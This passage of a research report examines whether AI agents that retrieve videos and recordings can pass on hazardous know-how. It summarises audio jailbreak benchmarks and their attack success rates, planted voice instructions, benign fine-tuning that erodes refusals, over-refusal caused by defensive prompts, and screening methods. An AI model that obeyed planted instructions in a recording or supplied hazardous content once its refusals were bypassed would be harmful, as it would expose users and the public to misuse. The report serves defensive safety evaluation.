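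The agent also has an advantage in choosing frames. *VideoBrain* (2026) explains that sparse sampling can miss important events, while dense sampling takes a lot of computation. Researchers have therefore developed methods that pick frames to suit the question. *LENS* (2026) zooms in on part of the picture when a detail matters and covers a longer stretch of time when the question is about a whole event. *Towards Fast and Effective Long Video Understanding of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts how widely its frames are spread according to the question. Both report better answers on long videos than earlier selection methods produced. Gemini's agentic mode does something similar in a commercial product.

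Liu and colleagues tried two methods of choosing frames this way on their brief events and found no consistent gain. One method included frames from 567 of the 609 events, while even spacing included frames from 582. But events of a second or less are hard for a selector to find, and a slide shown for 40 seconds is much easier.

Selecting frames by their similarity to a question helps a filter less than it helps an agent. If the agent asks "How much kaolin?", the software can find a slide with the word "kaolin" on it, but a filter's question, "Is anything here dangerous?", doesn't resemble any particular frame, especially if the dangerous part looks like ordinary laboratory work. A filter for one specific hazard could search for the equipment or labels associated with it, but the agent's question would still be more precise.

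Filters that convert a video to text can also miss harmful videos when the captioning model refuses to describe them. In tests for *UNIVID* (2026), a video moderation system that relies on written descriptions, commercial models refused in 12.9% of cases, leaving the caption empty. A text filter would pass an empty caption, even though the refusal may be the clearest sign that the video is harmful. Zhu and colleagues counted refusals as detections in their scoring, and a developer can easily do the same.

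Cost also pushes the filter toward a quicker look, because it has to check every video, while the agent can save its closest examination for the one or two that seem useful. A quick look can work for lectures, since 75 well-spaced frames will include the pottery slide whichever frames the agent loads later. A silent demonstration would require a thousand frames or more, and the results on brief events suggest that the filter might still not recognize what the hands are doing.

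## What audio jailbreak research shows about retrieved recordings

A model with native audio input can receive a lecturer's voice without a transcript. The best-studied safety problem with such models is the audio jailbreak, and some published success rates exceed 90%. These studies measure how models respond when a user makes a harmful request. In retrieval, the harmful material is in the source, so those rates cannot be assumed to apply to a hazardous lecture.

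### Three cases that are easy to confuse

The pottery lecture can illustrate the difference, with the glaze recipe again standing in for hazardous material.

| Case | Example |
|---|---|
| Harmful spoken request | The user asks aloud for the recipe, and the model answers from its weights |
| Hazardous recording | The user asks for a summary of the lecture, and the lecture contains the recipe |
| Planted instruction | A voice in the recording tells the agent to send the user's files to a stranger |

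When a user makes a harmful spoken request, the model has to recognize what the user wants and refuse. This is harder with a hazardous recording because "summarize this lecture" is an ordinary request, so the model or a filter has to judge the recording itself. To resist a planted instruction, the model has to ignore commands that don't come from the user.

The cases can overlap, for example when someone asks a harmful question about a hazardous lecture. But a success rate measured for one case is weak evidence about the others, and jailbreak benchmarks test harmful spoken requests.

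### What the benchmarks measured

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the three main benchmarks. It tested twelve audio-language models using 246 harmful requests, taken from existing text collections and read aloud by a computer voice. About 94% of its 245,355 audio samples are variants for attacks that work through sound. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as a success for the attacker. Its grades agreed almost perfectly with human judgments on 180 samples.

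*Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used 4,700 requests, 2,497 explicit and 2,203 implicit. It counted an answer as a success if the guard model Llama Guard 3 classified it as harmful and it was longer than a brief acknowledgment. *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) built its benchmark, AJailBench, from 1,495 prompts whose wording had already gotten past text models' refusals. It counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success.

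The table gives attack success rates for speech without any alteration to the sound. The figures from Cheng and colleagues are for explicit requests.

| Model | JALMBench | Jailbreak-AudioBench | AJailBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.3% | 0.7% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.7% | Not tested | 54.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3% | 16.8% | 55.2% |
| DiVA | 7.7% | Not tested | 75.2% |
| VITA-1.5 | 14.6% | 3.7% | Not tested |
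| SpeechGPT | 20.7% | 14.1% | 94.5% |
| SALMONN | 38.6% | 31.3% | 13.7% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9% | Not tested | 85.2% |

The choice of benchmark often affects the results more than the choice of model. DiVA looks unsafe on AJailBench but safe in another test, mainly because the AJailBench prompts are already jailbreaks. SALMONN has the lowest attack success rate on AJailBench but one of the highest on JALMBench. Song and colleagues note that SALMONN often fails to give useful answers to harmless questions too, so its low rate may partly reflect a lack of ability.

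Counting refusal phrases is also a crude measure. By that count, GPT-4o complied with 19.0% of the AJailBench prompts, but a separate grader found that 35.0% of its answers broke the content policy. The method can miss harmful answers that contain an apology and flag harmless ones that don't.

The highest success rates come from audio designed to defeat refusals. The strongest attack in JALMBench succeeded 96.2% of the time on average, and it also worked on GPT-4o-Audio. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, changing how a request sounds raised the success rate on the larger version of SALMONN by up to 28.6 percentage points, but changed the rate on GPT-4o-Audio by no more than 1.7 points and mostly lowered it on Qwen2-Audio.

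Ordinary differences between speakers matter much less. When Peng and colleagues varied the accent, the speaker's sex and the speech software, or used recordings of six people, the average success rate stayed between 21.5% and 24.5%. Some models were more sensitive. Spirit LM's rate rose from 27.2% with an American accent to about 40% with a British or Australian one. Switching to another language had a larger effect and tended to lower the rate, possibly because the models understood the requests less well.

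### The same request as text and as speech

Averaged over the twelve models in JALMBench, plain harmful requests succeeded 17.0% of the time as text and 21.5% as speech. Almost all of this gap comes from LLaMA-Omni rather than from a general weakness in audio. Without that model, the averages are about 17.7% for text and 18.1% for speech. Among the other models, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM were less safe with text, and VITA-1.0 was less safe with speech.

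| Requests and model | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, LLaMA-Omni | 9.6% | 58.9% |
| Plain requests, Qwen2-Audio | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| Plain requests, GLM-4-Voice | 18.7% | 19.5% |
| Jailbreak prompts, LLaMA-Omni | 67.7% | 85.2% |
| Jailbreak prompts, Qwen2-Audio | 64.8% | 55.2% |
| Jailbreak prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.2% | 54.8% |
| Jailbreak prompts, GPT-4o | 31.7% | 19.0% |

The plain requests come from JALMBench and the jailbreak prompts from AJailBench. Another table in the JALMBench paper lists 26.4% for GLM-4-Voice with speech, but the published average of 21.5% matches the individual results only if that figure is 19.5%. For the jailbreak prompts, the text figures are for the text models that the audio systems are built on. Three of the four systems refused more often when the prompt was spoken.

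More recent models show the same small difference on plain requests. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models and a 2025 version of GPT-4o's audio model with 100 harmful requests. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the answers averaged 0.04 for text and 0.05 for speech, even though the models left out the usual refusal phrases more often with speech (26% of answers, compared with 10% for text).

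OpenAI reported in its 2024 system card for GPT-4o that refusals transferred well from text to audio. The independent tests support that claim for plain requests to GPT-4o, but none of these studies included newer commercial models.

### Why safety training carries over, or doesn't

Developers usually build an audio-language model by taking a language model that has already been trained to refuse harmful text and adding an audio encoder, which turns sound into a form the model can process. One explanation for audio jailbreaks is that the refusal training doesn't extend to speech. If the model represents a spoken request very differently from the same words in writing, the spoken version may not trigger the refusal it learned for the written one.

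LLaMA-Omni is the clearest example. Peng and colleagues found that written harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups in the activity of the model's last layer, but spoken ones all fell into one group. Qwen2-Audio kept harmful and harmless requests apart in both forms, and jailbreaks succeeded against it at nearly the same rate in text and speech.

Peng and colleagues conclude that the most promising designs are those like GLM-4-Voice, which converts sound into discrete units and trains on them mixed with text. LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio instead use continuous features, strings of numbers that can take any value. But the evidence for this recommendation is thin. Qwen2-Audio and DiVA, the two open models with the lowest jailbreak success rates for plain speech, both use continuous features, while SpeechGPT and Spirit LM use discrete units and had higher rates. How a developer trains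 the connection between sound and text may matter more than which format the model uses.

Chen and colleagues offer a seemingly opposite explanation. They argue that a close match between speech and text is itself dangerous, because a jailbreak that works in writing will then also work when spoken. They call this the "alignment curse", where "alignment" means that match.

Their argument rests on a mathematical limit:

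|P(speech) − P(text)| ≤ √(δ / 2)

P is the probability of an unsafe answer to the spoken or written version of a prompt. δ is an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's internal representations of the two versions. If δ is 0.02, the two probabilities can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If δ is 2 or more, the formula allows any difference.

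Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence for three text jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The harm scores in the table aren't probabilities, so the comparison with the limit is only approximate.

| Estimated divergence | Largest difference allowed | Harm score, text | Harm score, speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 points | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 0.22 | 33 points | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 3.33 | No limit | 0.62 | 0.36 |

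The two explanations are compatible. The formula applies to good and bad behavior alike, so a close match carries both refusals and weaknesses over to speech. Chen and colleagues also found small divergences for plain harmful requests, which the models mostly refused in both forms. When the match is poor, a model can be more or less safe with speech than with text. With speech, LLaMA-Omni became much less safe, while jailbreaks lost more than half their effect on InteractiveOmni, another poorly matched model.

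Developers of a model like LLaMA-Omni need to add safety training with speech, while developers of a well-matched model mostly need to improve its protection against text jailbreaks, which would also help with speech. Chen and colleagues treat δ as zero in the extreme case, a system that transcribes all speech and passes only the text to the model. This is correct if the transcript is accurate.

### What the defences achieved

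Peng and colleagues tested five defences, none designed for audio. Two were filters that check the model's written answer, and three were system prompts, standing instructions that told the model to reject harmful input. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) compared a system prompt with VoiceShield, a guard model that checks the sound before the audio-language model receives it. They tested ten open models on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, and also recorded how often the models refused the harmless requests.

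| Defence | Success of plain harmful speech | Average with attacks included | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Peng and colleagues) | 21.5% | 53.7% | Not reported |
| Llama Guard 3 on answers | 0.4% | 35.7% | Not reported |
| Microsoft's Azure filter on answers | 12.6% | 43.1% | Not reported |
| Best of three system prompts | 9.4% | 34.1% | Not reported |
| None (Feng and colleagues) | 7.1% | 24.5% | 17.1% |
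| VoiceShield | 4.4% | 16.5% | 30.7% |
| System prompt | 0.3% | 6.4% | 46.1% |

Checking the answer with Llama Guard 3 nearly eliminated successful attacks in plain speech. This makes sense because the answer is text whether the request was spoken or written, and the filter was trained to check text answers. The filter barely affected the models' accuracy on a quiz, while the strongest system prompt reduced it by up to 6.3%. But none of the five defences brought the success rate of the strongest attack below 75%.

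Feng and colleagues compared VoiceShield with a defensive system prompt. The prompt was more effective, but with it the models refused almost half of the harmless requests. VoiceShield refused fewer and took only 0.14 seconds per request. It cut the success rate of openly worded jailbreaks from 17.6% to 0.4%, but had almost no effect on an attack that varied how the request sounded (45.8% without it, 44.1% with it). On recordings that consisted mostly of harmless speech, it lowered the rate only from 16.5% to 15.2%. That result is probably the most relevant to lectures, in which the hazardous part may take up one minute of fifty.

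All the speech in this comparison came from a computer voice, and none of the ten models was a closed commercial system. Feng and colleagues therefore describe the results as evidence of vulnerability under controlled conditions rather than an estimate of how often attacks would succeed in practice.

### How harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

A developer who adapts an audio-language model to a new task can weaken its safety without using any harmful data. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three open models on harmless spoken questions and answers, then played the models 520 harmful requests from a public test set.

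The largest change was in Kimi-Audio, whose rate of harmful answers rose from 4.62% to 87.12% after the researchers trained it on the quarter of the harmless samples whose wording was closest in meaning to harmful requests. Training on a random quarter raised the rate only to 5.38%. A random half lowered it to 2.88%, but a random three-quarters raised it to 32.69%. On a second set of harmful requests, training on the closest quarter raised the rate from 14.16% to 26.30%. The 87.12% figure is therefore a worst case, but the results from random samples show that a developer could seriously weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

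It is also hard to predict whether audio or text training will do more harm. Roh and colleagues trained two of the models on the same material, once as audio and once as text. For Audio Flamingo 3, audio training raised the rate from 7.69% to 20.19%, while text training lowered it to 2.12%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, text training did more harm than audio training.

The audio encoders stayed unchanged during fine-tuning, so the cause must lie in the language model. Roh and colleagues found that a signal associated with refusing weakened in its later layers. They conclude that the models still recognized harmful requests but stopped refusing them. This evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5-Omni, because the method compares requests the original model refused with those it answered, and the original Qwen2.5-Omni answered only one of the 520. Still, a system prompt with safety instructions brought the rate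 close to zero on the main test for all three models, so they had evidently kept the ability to refuse.

### From spoken requests to retrieved recordings

Applying audio jailbreak findings to retrieved recordings requires three assumptions: that models' safeguards are weaker for speech than for text, that models respond to a recording they have fetched as they would to a user's request, and that an ordinary lecture affects them the same way attack audio does.

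Some models' safeguards are much weaker for speech than for text, but most recent models in these tests respond to plain requests about the same way in both forms. A developer therefore has to test the particular model, especially after fine-tuning it.

The comparison between a recording and a request is even weaker. In a benchmark, the user asks for something harmful and the model should refuse. A model could refuse nearly every harmful spoken request and still summarize every hazardous lecture if the user asks only for a summary. In this respect, jailbreak success rates may understate the risk from recordings.

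The benchmark results may also overstate the risk, because the models tested have to supply the harmful content from their weights. If that knowledge has been removed from a model's weights, a successful jailbreak might produce a willing but useless answer. The model would become dangerous only if a source supplied the missing knowledge, and a test with no source cannot measure that risk.

Attack audio also differs from an ordinary lecture because a lecturer speaks to people and has no reason to adapt the sound to a model's weaknesses. In several of the attacks, researchers try dozens or hundreds of versions of each request and count the request as a success if any version works. A retrieved lecture exists in only one version. The 96.2% figure therefore doesn't apply to ordinary lectures, although someone who wanted to get a hazardous recording past a model could alter it.

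None of these benchmarks includes a recording that an agent retrieved, and Feng and colleagues list audio retrieval among the settings that future tests should cover. The web-page study by Nawal and colleagues included retrieved text, but its requests were harmful, so it also did not test a neutral request combined with a hazardous source.

### What this means for filters and refusals

Audio jailbreaks matter little to a filter that reads transcripts, because it judges what the words would teach. The lecturer's tone or accent matters only if it causes transcription errors. Song and colleagues offer some support for this. In one part of their test, they altered the audio only in ways that kept the meaning of machine transcripts intact, and the jailbreak success rate against GPT-4o still rose from 23.5% to 31.4%. A text filter would have received roughly the same words before and after the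 change. But if the filter is itself a language model, wording designed to defeat refusals would survive transcription and could mislead it too.

A developer could also build a filter on the model's own audio encoder. This would avoid cases where a speech recognizer garbles a term for the filter but the model still understands it. The filter would also keep working after fine-tuning that leaves the encoder unchanged. However, anything the encoder loses or distorts would affect both the filter and the model.

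Some evidence suggests that the encoder's output alone is a poor basis for judging content. In the three models that Cheng and colleagues examined, the encoder grouped altered recordings mainly by how they sounded, not by what the speaker said. In Qwen2-Audio, grouping by meaning appeared only by the eighth layer of the language model. A filter might therefore work better if it used information from the later layers, but the developer would have to recheck it after each fine-tuning. VoiceShield, which is based on Whisper, also had trouble when the sound varied.

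Whichever layers the filter uses, its training data would need to include lectures, because a classifier trained to recognize harmful requests may not flag a calm explanation that contains no request.

Model refusal is the least dependable barrier against hazardous recordings. Its strength varies greatly between models, fine-tuning can weaken it, and it depends mainly on the user's request. Removing hazardous knowledge from the weights might weaken it further, because a model that knows little about a hazardous subject may not recognize that a lecture teaches it. A strict system prompt can restore refusals, but few developers would keep it if it also made an agent reject nearly half of all harmless lectures.

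## What recordings add to text, for models and for people

If a hazardous recording gets past a filter, the harm depends on what it adds to the text the filter lets through. For a model, even a recording with nothing original in it can add a lot. Suppose a filter blocks every article that contains the glaze recipe but passes the pottery lecture. Even if the potter is only reading out one of those articles, the model gets a recipe it could not otherwise have fetched.

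A person can open the articles or the lecture without the agent, so the agent matters to them only if it helps more than the recording alone. The evidence on models comes from benchmarks built on educational videos, and the best evidence on people comes from a laboratory trial.

### What models learn from a lecture

*Video-MMMU* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can apply what a video teaches. It uses 300 college-level YouTube videos, averaging about eight and a half minutes, on 30 subjects from accounting to pharmacy. Each video has three questions. The first asks for something said or shown in the video, the second tests whether the viewer understood it, and the third asks the viewer to apply it to a new case. For instance, one physics video explains how to find an object's displacement from the area under a velocity graph, and its third question uses a graph that dips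 below zero, unlike any in the video.

Models and a group of senior undergraduates answered this third question both before and after watching. Hu and colleagues then calculated the knowledge gain:

Knowledge gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100% − accuracy before)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that happened. Going from 90% to 95% is a gain of 50%, while going from 0% to 5% is a gain of 5%. Before the videos, the students got 178 of the 300 questions wrong. Afterward, they corrected 72 of these but missed 13 that they had previously answered correctly, so their gain was (72 − 13) / 178, or 33.1%.

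The table gives results from January 2025. The "before" figures follow from the published counts of changed answers.

| | Correct before | Correct after | Knowledge gain | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.7% | 60.3% | 33.1% | 10.7% |
| GPT-4o | 47.7% | 55.7% | 15.6% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.3% | 55.7% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| InternVL2-8B | 37.0% | 31.7% | −8.5% | 55.0% |

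GPT-4o scored higher than the students before the video but lower than them after it, even though it had the highest gain of the 14 models. Five models scored worse after the video. Small differences between models mean little, since Claude's published gain is 11.4% but its counts imply a gain closer to 8%.

The comparison probably makes the models look worse than they are. GPT-4o received only 50 frames per video and Claude only 20, and the main test included no transcripts. The students also knew from their first attempt what to look for in the video. When the researchers added transcripts for Claude and one open model, scores improved on the first two kinds of question but fell on the third.

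Many of the models' failures also have little bearing on hazardous instructions. Annotators examined a sample of 100 wrong answers by Claude to the third kind of question. In 64 of them, the model had recalled the right method from the video but failed to adapt it to the new case. Someone who wants the glaze recipe doesn't need the model to adapt anything. Their request is closer to the first kind of question, which only asks for information from the video. GPT-4o got 66% of those right, Claude 72% and the students 84%.

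A model can also make mistakes when it copies a method from a video. After one physics video, GPT-4o correctly switched to reading the answer off a graph, but it read −2.0 where the line crossed the axis at −1.5.

These scores date from early 2025, and all of the commercial models have since been replaced. The test also has two limits that would remain even with newer models. Nobody received the same lesson in writing, so the test cannot show whether a video teaches a model more than text would. The models also had ordinary training, so they already knew a good deal about most subjects. A model with a subject filtered out of its weights would have more to gain from a video but less background for understanding it.

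### What the pictures contribute

A model can sometimes answer questions about a lecture from general knowledge. *Video-MMLU* (Song, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured this by quizzing text-only models without showing them any of the lecture. The benchmark has 1,065 short lectures, mostly on mathematics, and 15,746 quiz questions. The text-only Qwen2.5-72B scored 40.5%. GPT-4o, which had frames but no subtitles, scored 44.9%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 71.2%.

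GPT-4o's small lead suggests that the frames hardly helped, but it comes from comparing two unrelated models. Some vision models in the benchmark, from the InternVL2.5 series, allow a fairer comparison because they are built on Qwen2.5 language models that were also tested on the quiz without frames.

| Underlying language model | Quiz score without frames | Score of the vision model with frames |
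|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.0% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.9% | 61.7% |

The vision models had extra training, which may account for some of the improvement, but a difference of 13 to 26 points suggests that the frames supplied a lot of information the language models lacked.

The quiz has some weaknesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions, which may have contributed to its high score, and Qwen2.5-72B graded the answers, including its own. The averages also give the three subjects equal weight, although 90% of the lectures are on mathematics. In mathematics alone, GPT-4o scored 33.1%, lower than the 37.6% that Qwen2.5-72B scored without frames.

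Models generally did better on physics and chemistry, where the lectures contain more written explanation, than on mathematics, where the lectures rely more on formulas and moving diagrams. The researchers conclude that models depend more on text in the frames than on animation. This evidence is indirect, because the subjects may also differ in difficulty. If the conclusion is right, it helps filters, because text-recognition software can extract the part of a picture that models use best.

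A more recent benchmark supports the first half of that conclusion. *LEMON* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 2,277 lecture segments from 29 courses in mathematics, computing, electronics and robotics. The segments average a little over three minutes. GPT-5 correctly answered 97.3% of the questions about reading on-screen text and solved 84.4% of the problems shown on screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.0% and 87.8% on the same two tasks.

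They scored only 23.7% and 22.6% at putting events from a lecture in order, which would matter for a procedure whose steps must be done in sequence. But Qwen3-Omni, an open model, scored 65.8% on the same task, so not all models have this weakness. An agent could also get the order in which the lecturer said things from a timestamped transcript.

Yu and colleagues then compared video without sound, video with subtitles and video with sound, using three of the benchmark's six types of task.

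| Model | Pictures only | With subtitles | With sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.7% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 80.0% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.9% | 78.8% | Not tested |
| Ola, a small open model | 68.6% | 80.0% | 66.5% |

The speech added only two to five points for the stronger models. This is surprising because the researchers had revised or dropped questions that a test model could answer equally well without the sound or subtitles. But the comparison excluded questions specifically about listening, and some of the correct answers must have come from general knowledge.

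The first column matters most for a filter. Gemini answered more than four out of five of these questions without the lecturer's words, so a filter that checks only transcripts would have examined none of the material Gemini received.

The table has no column for the transcript alone, so it cannot show how much a model would lose without the pictures. Liang and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they removed the frames, but they had picked questions that need the pictures.

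All three benchmarks in this section also focus on lectures and worked problems. In a laboratory demonstration, more of the lesson may be in hand movements and how the materials look, and good scores on slides are weak evidence of how well a model would understand those.

### The Active Site trial

The main evidence on people is a randomized trial by the research organization Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial tested whether language models help beginners do practical laboratory work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They worked in a laboratory in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

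An independent statistician assigned 76 people at random to use the internet without language models, and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Both groups could watch YouTube. The models ran without safety classifiers. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

The five tasks used harmless materials but together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

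The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The percentages for the tasks other than cell culture were calculated from the published differences and ratios.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Pipetting (measuring small volumes of liquid) | 77.6% | 81.8% |
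| Cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Production of a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, five without language models and four with them. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, although the one for cell culture comes close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with language models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the others, a statistically significant difference. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner on average.

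The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, far above what they observed. At the observed rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models might not have helped, or might have doubled the success rate, but a tenfold increase is very unlikely.

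Participants with language models also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of them reached the step than participants without models. This suggests real but modest help, because getting partway doesn't produce a working result.

All of this concerns models from mid-2025. GPT-5 became available to participants only about six weeks into the trial, and Hong and colleagues caution against using the results as a worst-case estimate for newer systems.

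### What participants said about YouTube

In surveys at the end of the trial, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The paper reports that they preferred it to any single language model, but only one group had access to language models. The other group could compare YouTube only with other websites.

In the group with language models, participants may still have found the models as a whole more helpful than YouTube. They could choose among models from three companies, which may have divided their votes, while YouTube counted as one resource. They also used language models more often than any one website, averaging 23 prompts a day.

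The survey records opinions, which may not match what actually helped. Hong and colleagues therefore compared participants' YouTube searches with their success at cell culture. They found no evidence that the number of searches changed the effect of having language models (P = 0.38). In the internet-only group, people who searched more tended to succeed more often. An increase of one standard deviation in searches went with 1.62 times the odds of success (range 0.99 to 2.67). In the group with language models, the figure was 1.08 (range 0.52 to 2.30).

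These numbers are consistent with models partly replacing videos, but also with chance. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and diligent participants may both search more and do better in the laboratory. The number of searches is also weak evidence of what people watched.

Beginners in the trial valued videos highly, whichever sources they had. But everyone had access to YouTube, so the trial cannot show how much video adds to text.

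### Tacit knowledge

Hong and colleagues suggest that participants valued YouTube because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words and people usually learn by watching and doing. Their examples are keeping a sample free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. They think a demonstration may teach such skills better than a text conversation. In the pottery lecture, the equivalent is knowing when the glaze is thick enough, which the potter describes only as "until it looks right".

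The suggestion is plausible, but the trial gives it only limited support. Experts expected beginners to find cell culture difficult because it involves so much tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at it. Videos may have taught them the technique, they may have learned it through weeks of practice with unlimited attempts, or the task may require less tacit knowledge than the experts assumed. Far more people failed at molecular cloning, where much of the difficulty was in choosing the correct DNA fragments and chemicals.

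If tacit knowledge is hard to put into words, an agent that answers in text will have trouble passing it on. The agent could watch the potter lift the stirring stick and report that the glaze should run off in an even sheet. That description is more useful than "until it looks right", but probably less useful than watching the three seconds of video. The agent could also send the user to the right minute of the recording, and the user would then learn the skill from the recording.

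An agent that could watch the user work might teach more. It could compare the user's glaze with the potter's and point out that the user's needs more water. In the trial, 60% of the participants with language models already did something similar by uploading images for analysis, but those who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Hong and colleagues propose better tools for this, such as augmented reality, which overlays instructions on what the user sees. It is still unknown whether such tools would make retrieved demonstrations more useful.

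A model can exactly repeat names and quantities from slides and speech, but much of a manual skill is lost when the model puts it into words. This is a reason for developers to screen slides and speech first.

### What the agent adds for someone who can press play

O'Brien and colleagues discuss the objection that people can find public material without an agent. A skeptic can raise it even after accepting that recordings contain information missing from screened text. Much of what lecturers teach is also in textbooks and papers, which a determined person can read. On this view, blocking the agent's access inconveniences students and stops almost nobody else.

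The trial partly supports this argument. Participants with only the internet were about as likely to complete the core tasks as those who also had language models, even though the models had the relevant knowledge in their weights and no safety classifiers. A filtered model that recovers part of that knowledge from a lecture would probably not have helped more than those models did, at least in that generation.

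The point about print is weaker for the model itself. The text filter can block a textbook, but a lecture with the same material then becomes a way around the filter. The point holds for people, who can read the textbook without the agent, but it assumes that they can find the right material, read its language and understand it. An agent could help with each of these, though the evidence for how much it helps varies.

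An agent can often search faster than a person, as in the contest tasks that Jäckl and colleagues studied. The extra speed should matter little for a common technique with dozens of good tutorials, and more when the useful minute is somewhere in a hundred hours of conference recordings. The second case is conjecture, because neither the search studies nor the trial measured whether faster searching makes practical work more successful.

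Models can also translate lectures, as Yu and colleagues showed by testing them on lecture content in eight target languages. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored about 60 out of 100. The measures used to compare languages reward wording close to a reference translation, so a score of 60 doesn't mean 40% of the content was wrong. Models did better in French and German than in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Even a rough translation is a large improvement for a viewer who doesn't speak the lecturer's language, but some video platforms already translate captions automatically, so they may not need an agent.

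The most worrying of these possibilities, that an agent could combine several recordings and documents into one working procedure, also has the least evidence. In the trial, language models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. They did much worse at molecular cloning, where they often made mistakes both in analyzing DNA sequences and in recommending materials to match. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Newer models may do better, and Hong and colleagues mention specialized biology systems that make fewer such errors. None of this tests whether an agent can fill the gaps in one lecture with material from another.

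Of a model's advantages over a video, the trial best supports its ability to respond to follow-up questions, such as why a step went wrong. Participants with language models needed a median of three attempts to succeed at cell culture, compared with four for the others, and the progress data also suggest that the models helped. The trial doesn't show which conversations helped, or whether any of those were about a video.

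Those models could also draw on knowledge in their weights. A filtered model would have to rely much more on the recording. The *Video-MMMU* results suggest it would be better at repeating the lecturer's steps than at working out what to change when a step fails.

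## Ways to screen recordings, and what each catches

A developer can try to stop the glaze recipe when the agent chooses a source, when the lecture enters the model's context, or when the model writes its answer. Each kind of check covers only some of the five channels. Most published tests of these checks concern violence, sex, hate and similar harms, so they show how well a method handles speech or pictures in general, but not how many hazardous lectures it would catch.

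### Classifying captions and transcripts

The fastest check runs an ordinary text classifier on the caption track before the agent opens the recording. The captions already exist, so the only delay is the time the classifier takes. This check covers only speech, and only if the captions are accurate. For the pottery lecture, the classifier receives only the names of four common materials, so it must either let the recipe through or flag many harmless lectures on clay.

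Making a fresh transcript avoids relying on the uploader's captions, but it takes longer and introduces recognition errors, especially in technical terms. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early commercial use of this method. OpenAI transcribed both the user's speech and the model's spoken reply, ran its existing text moderation classifier on the transcripts, and blocked the reply if the classifier detected certain severe harms. It also blocked replies to spoken requests for erotic or violent content.

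In a safety test reported with this check, 93% of the model's spoken answers were safe, compared with 95% of its written ones. The test measured how safely the model answered, not how much harmful speech the classifier caught.

OpenAI also acknowledged that its tests scored transcripts of the model's replies, which would not show background noises, sound effects or an unexpected voice. It therefore built one detector to block music and another to block replies in unapproved voices. In English, the voice detector had a recall of 100% and a precision of 96%. Both detectors check only the model's output, so neither would help with a recording that an agent retrieves. OpenAI also had anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and poor audio quality weakened the model's safeguards, and many recorded lectures have all three.

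*AudioGuard*, a later system, transcribes speech with Whisper and passes the text to a small Google model trained to recognize 15 kinds of harmful content. On the English speech in its own benchmark, it correctly classified content as safe or unsafe 93.6% of the time, compared with 93.4% for Gemini 3, which received the audio directly. Transcribing first therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, although AudioGuard had the advantage of being trained on the benchmark's categories.

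The benchmark has equal numbers of harmless and unsafe examples, and its developers chose harmless ones that could easily cause a false alarm, such as news reports and safety training. A high score therefore requires few false alarms as well as few misses. The classifier's training examples were all in English, so it did much worse in other languages. Its F1 score was 86.2% in English, 62.1% in Chinese and 56.2% in Hindi.

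### Adding the text on the slides

A developer can check the quantities in the pottery lecture by running OCR on one frame every 40 seconds and adding the slide text to the transcript, so the classifier receives the names and amounts together.

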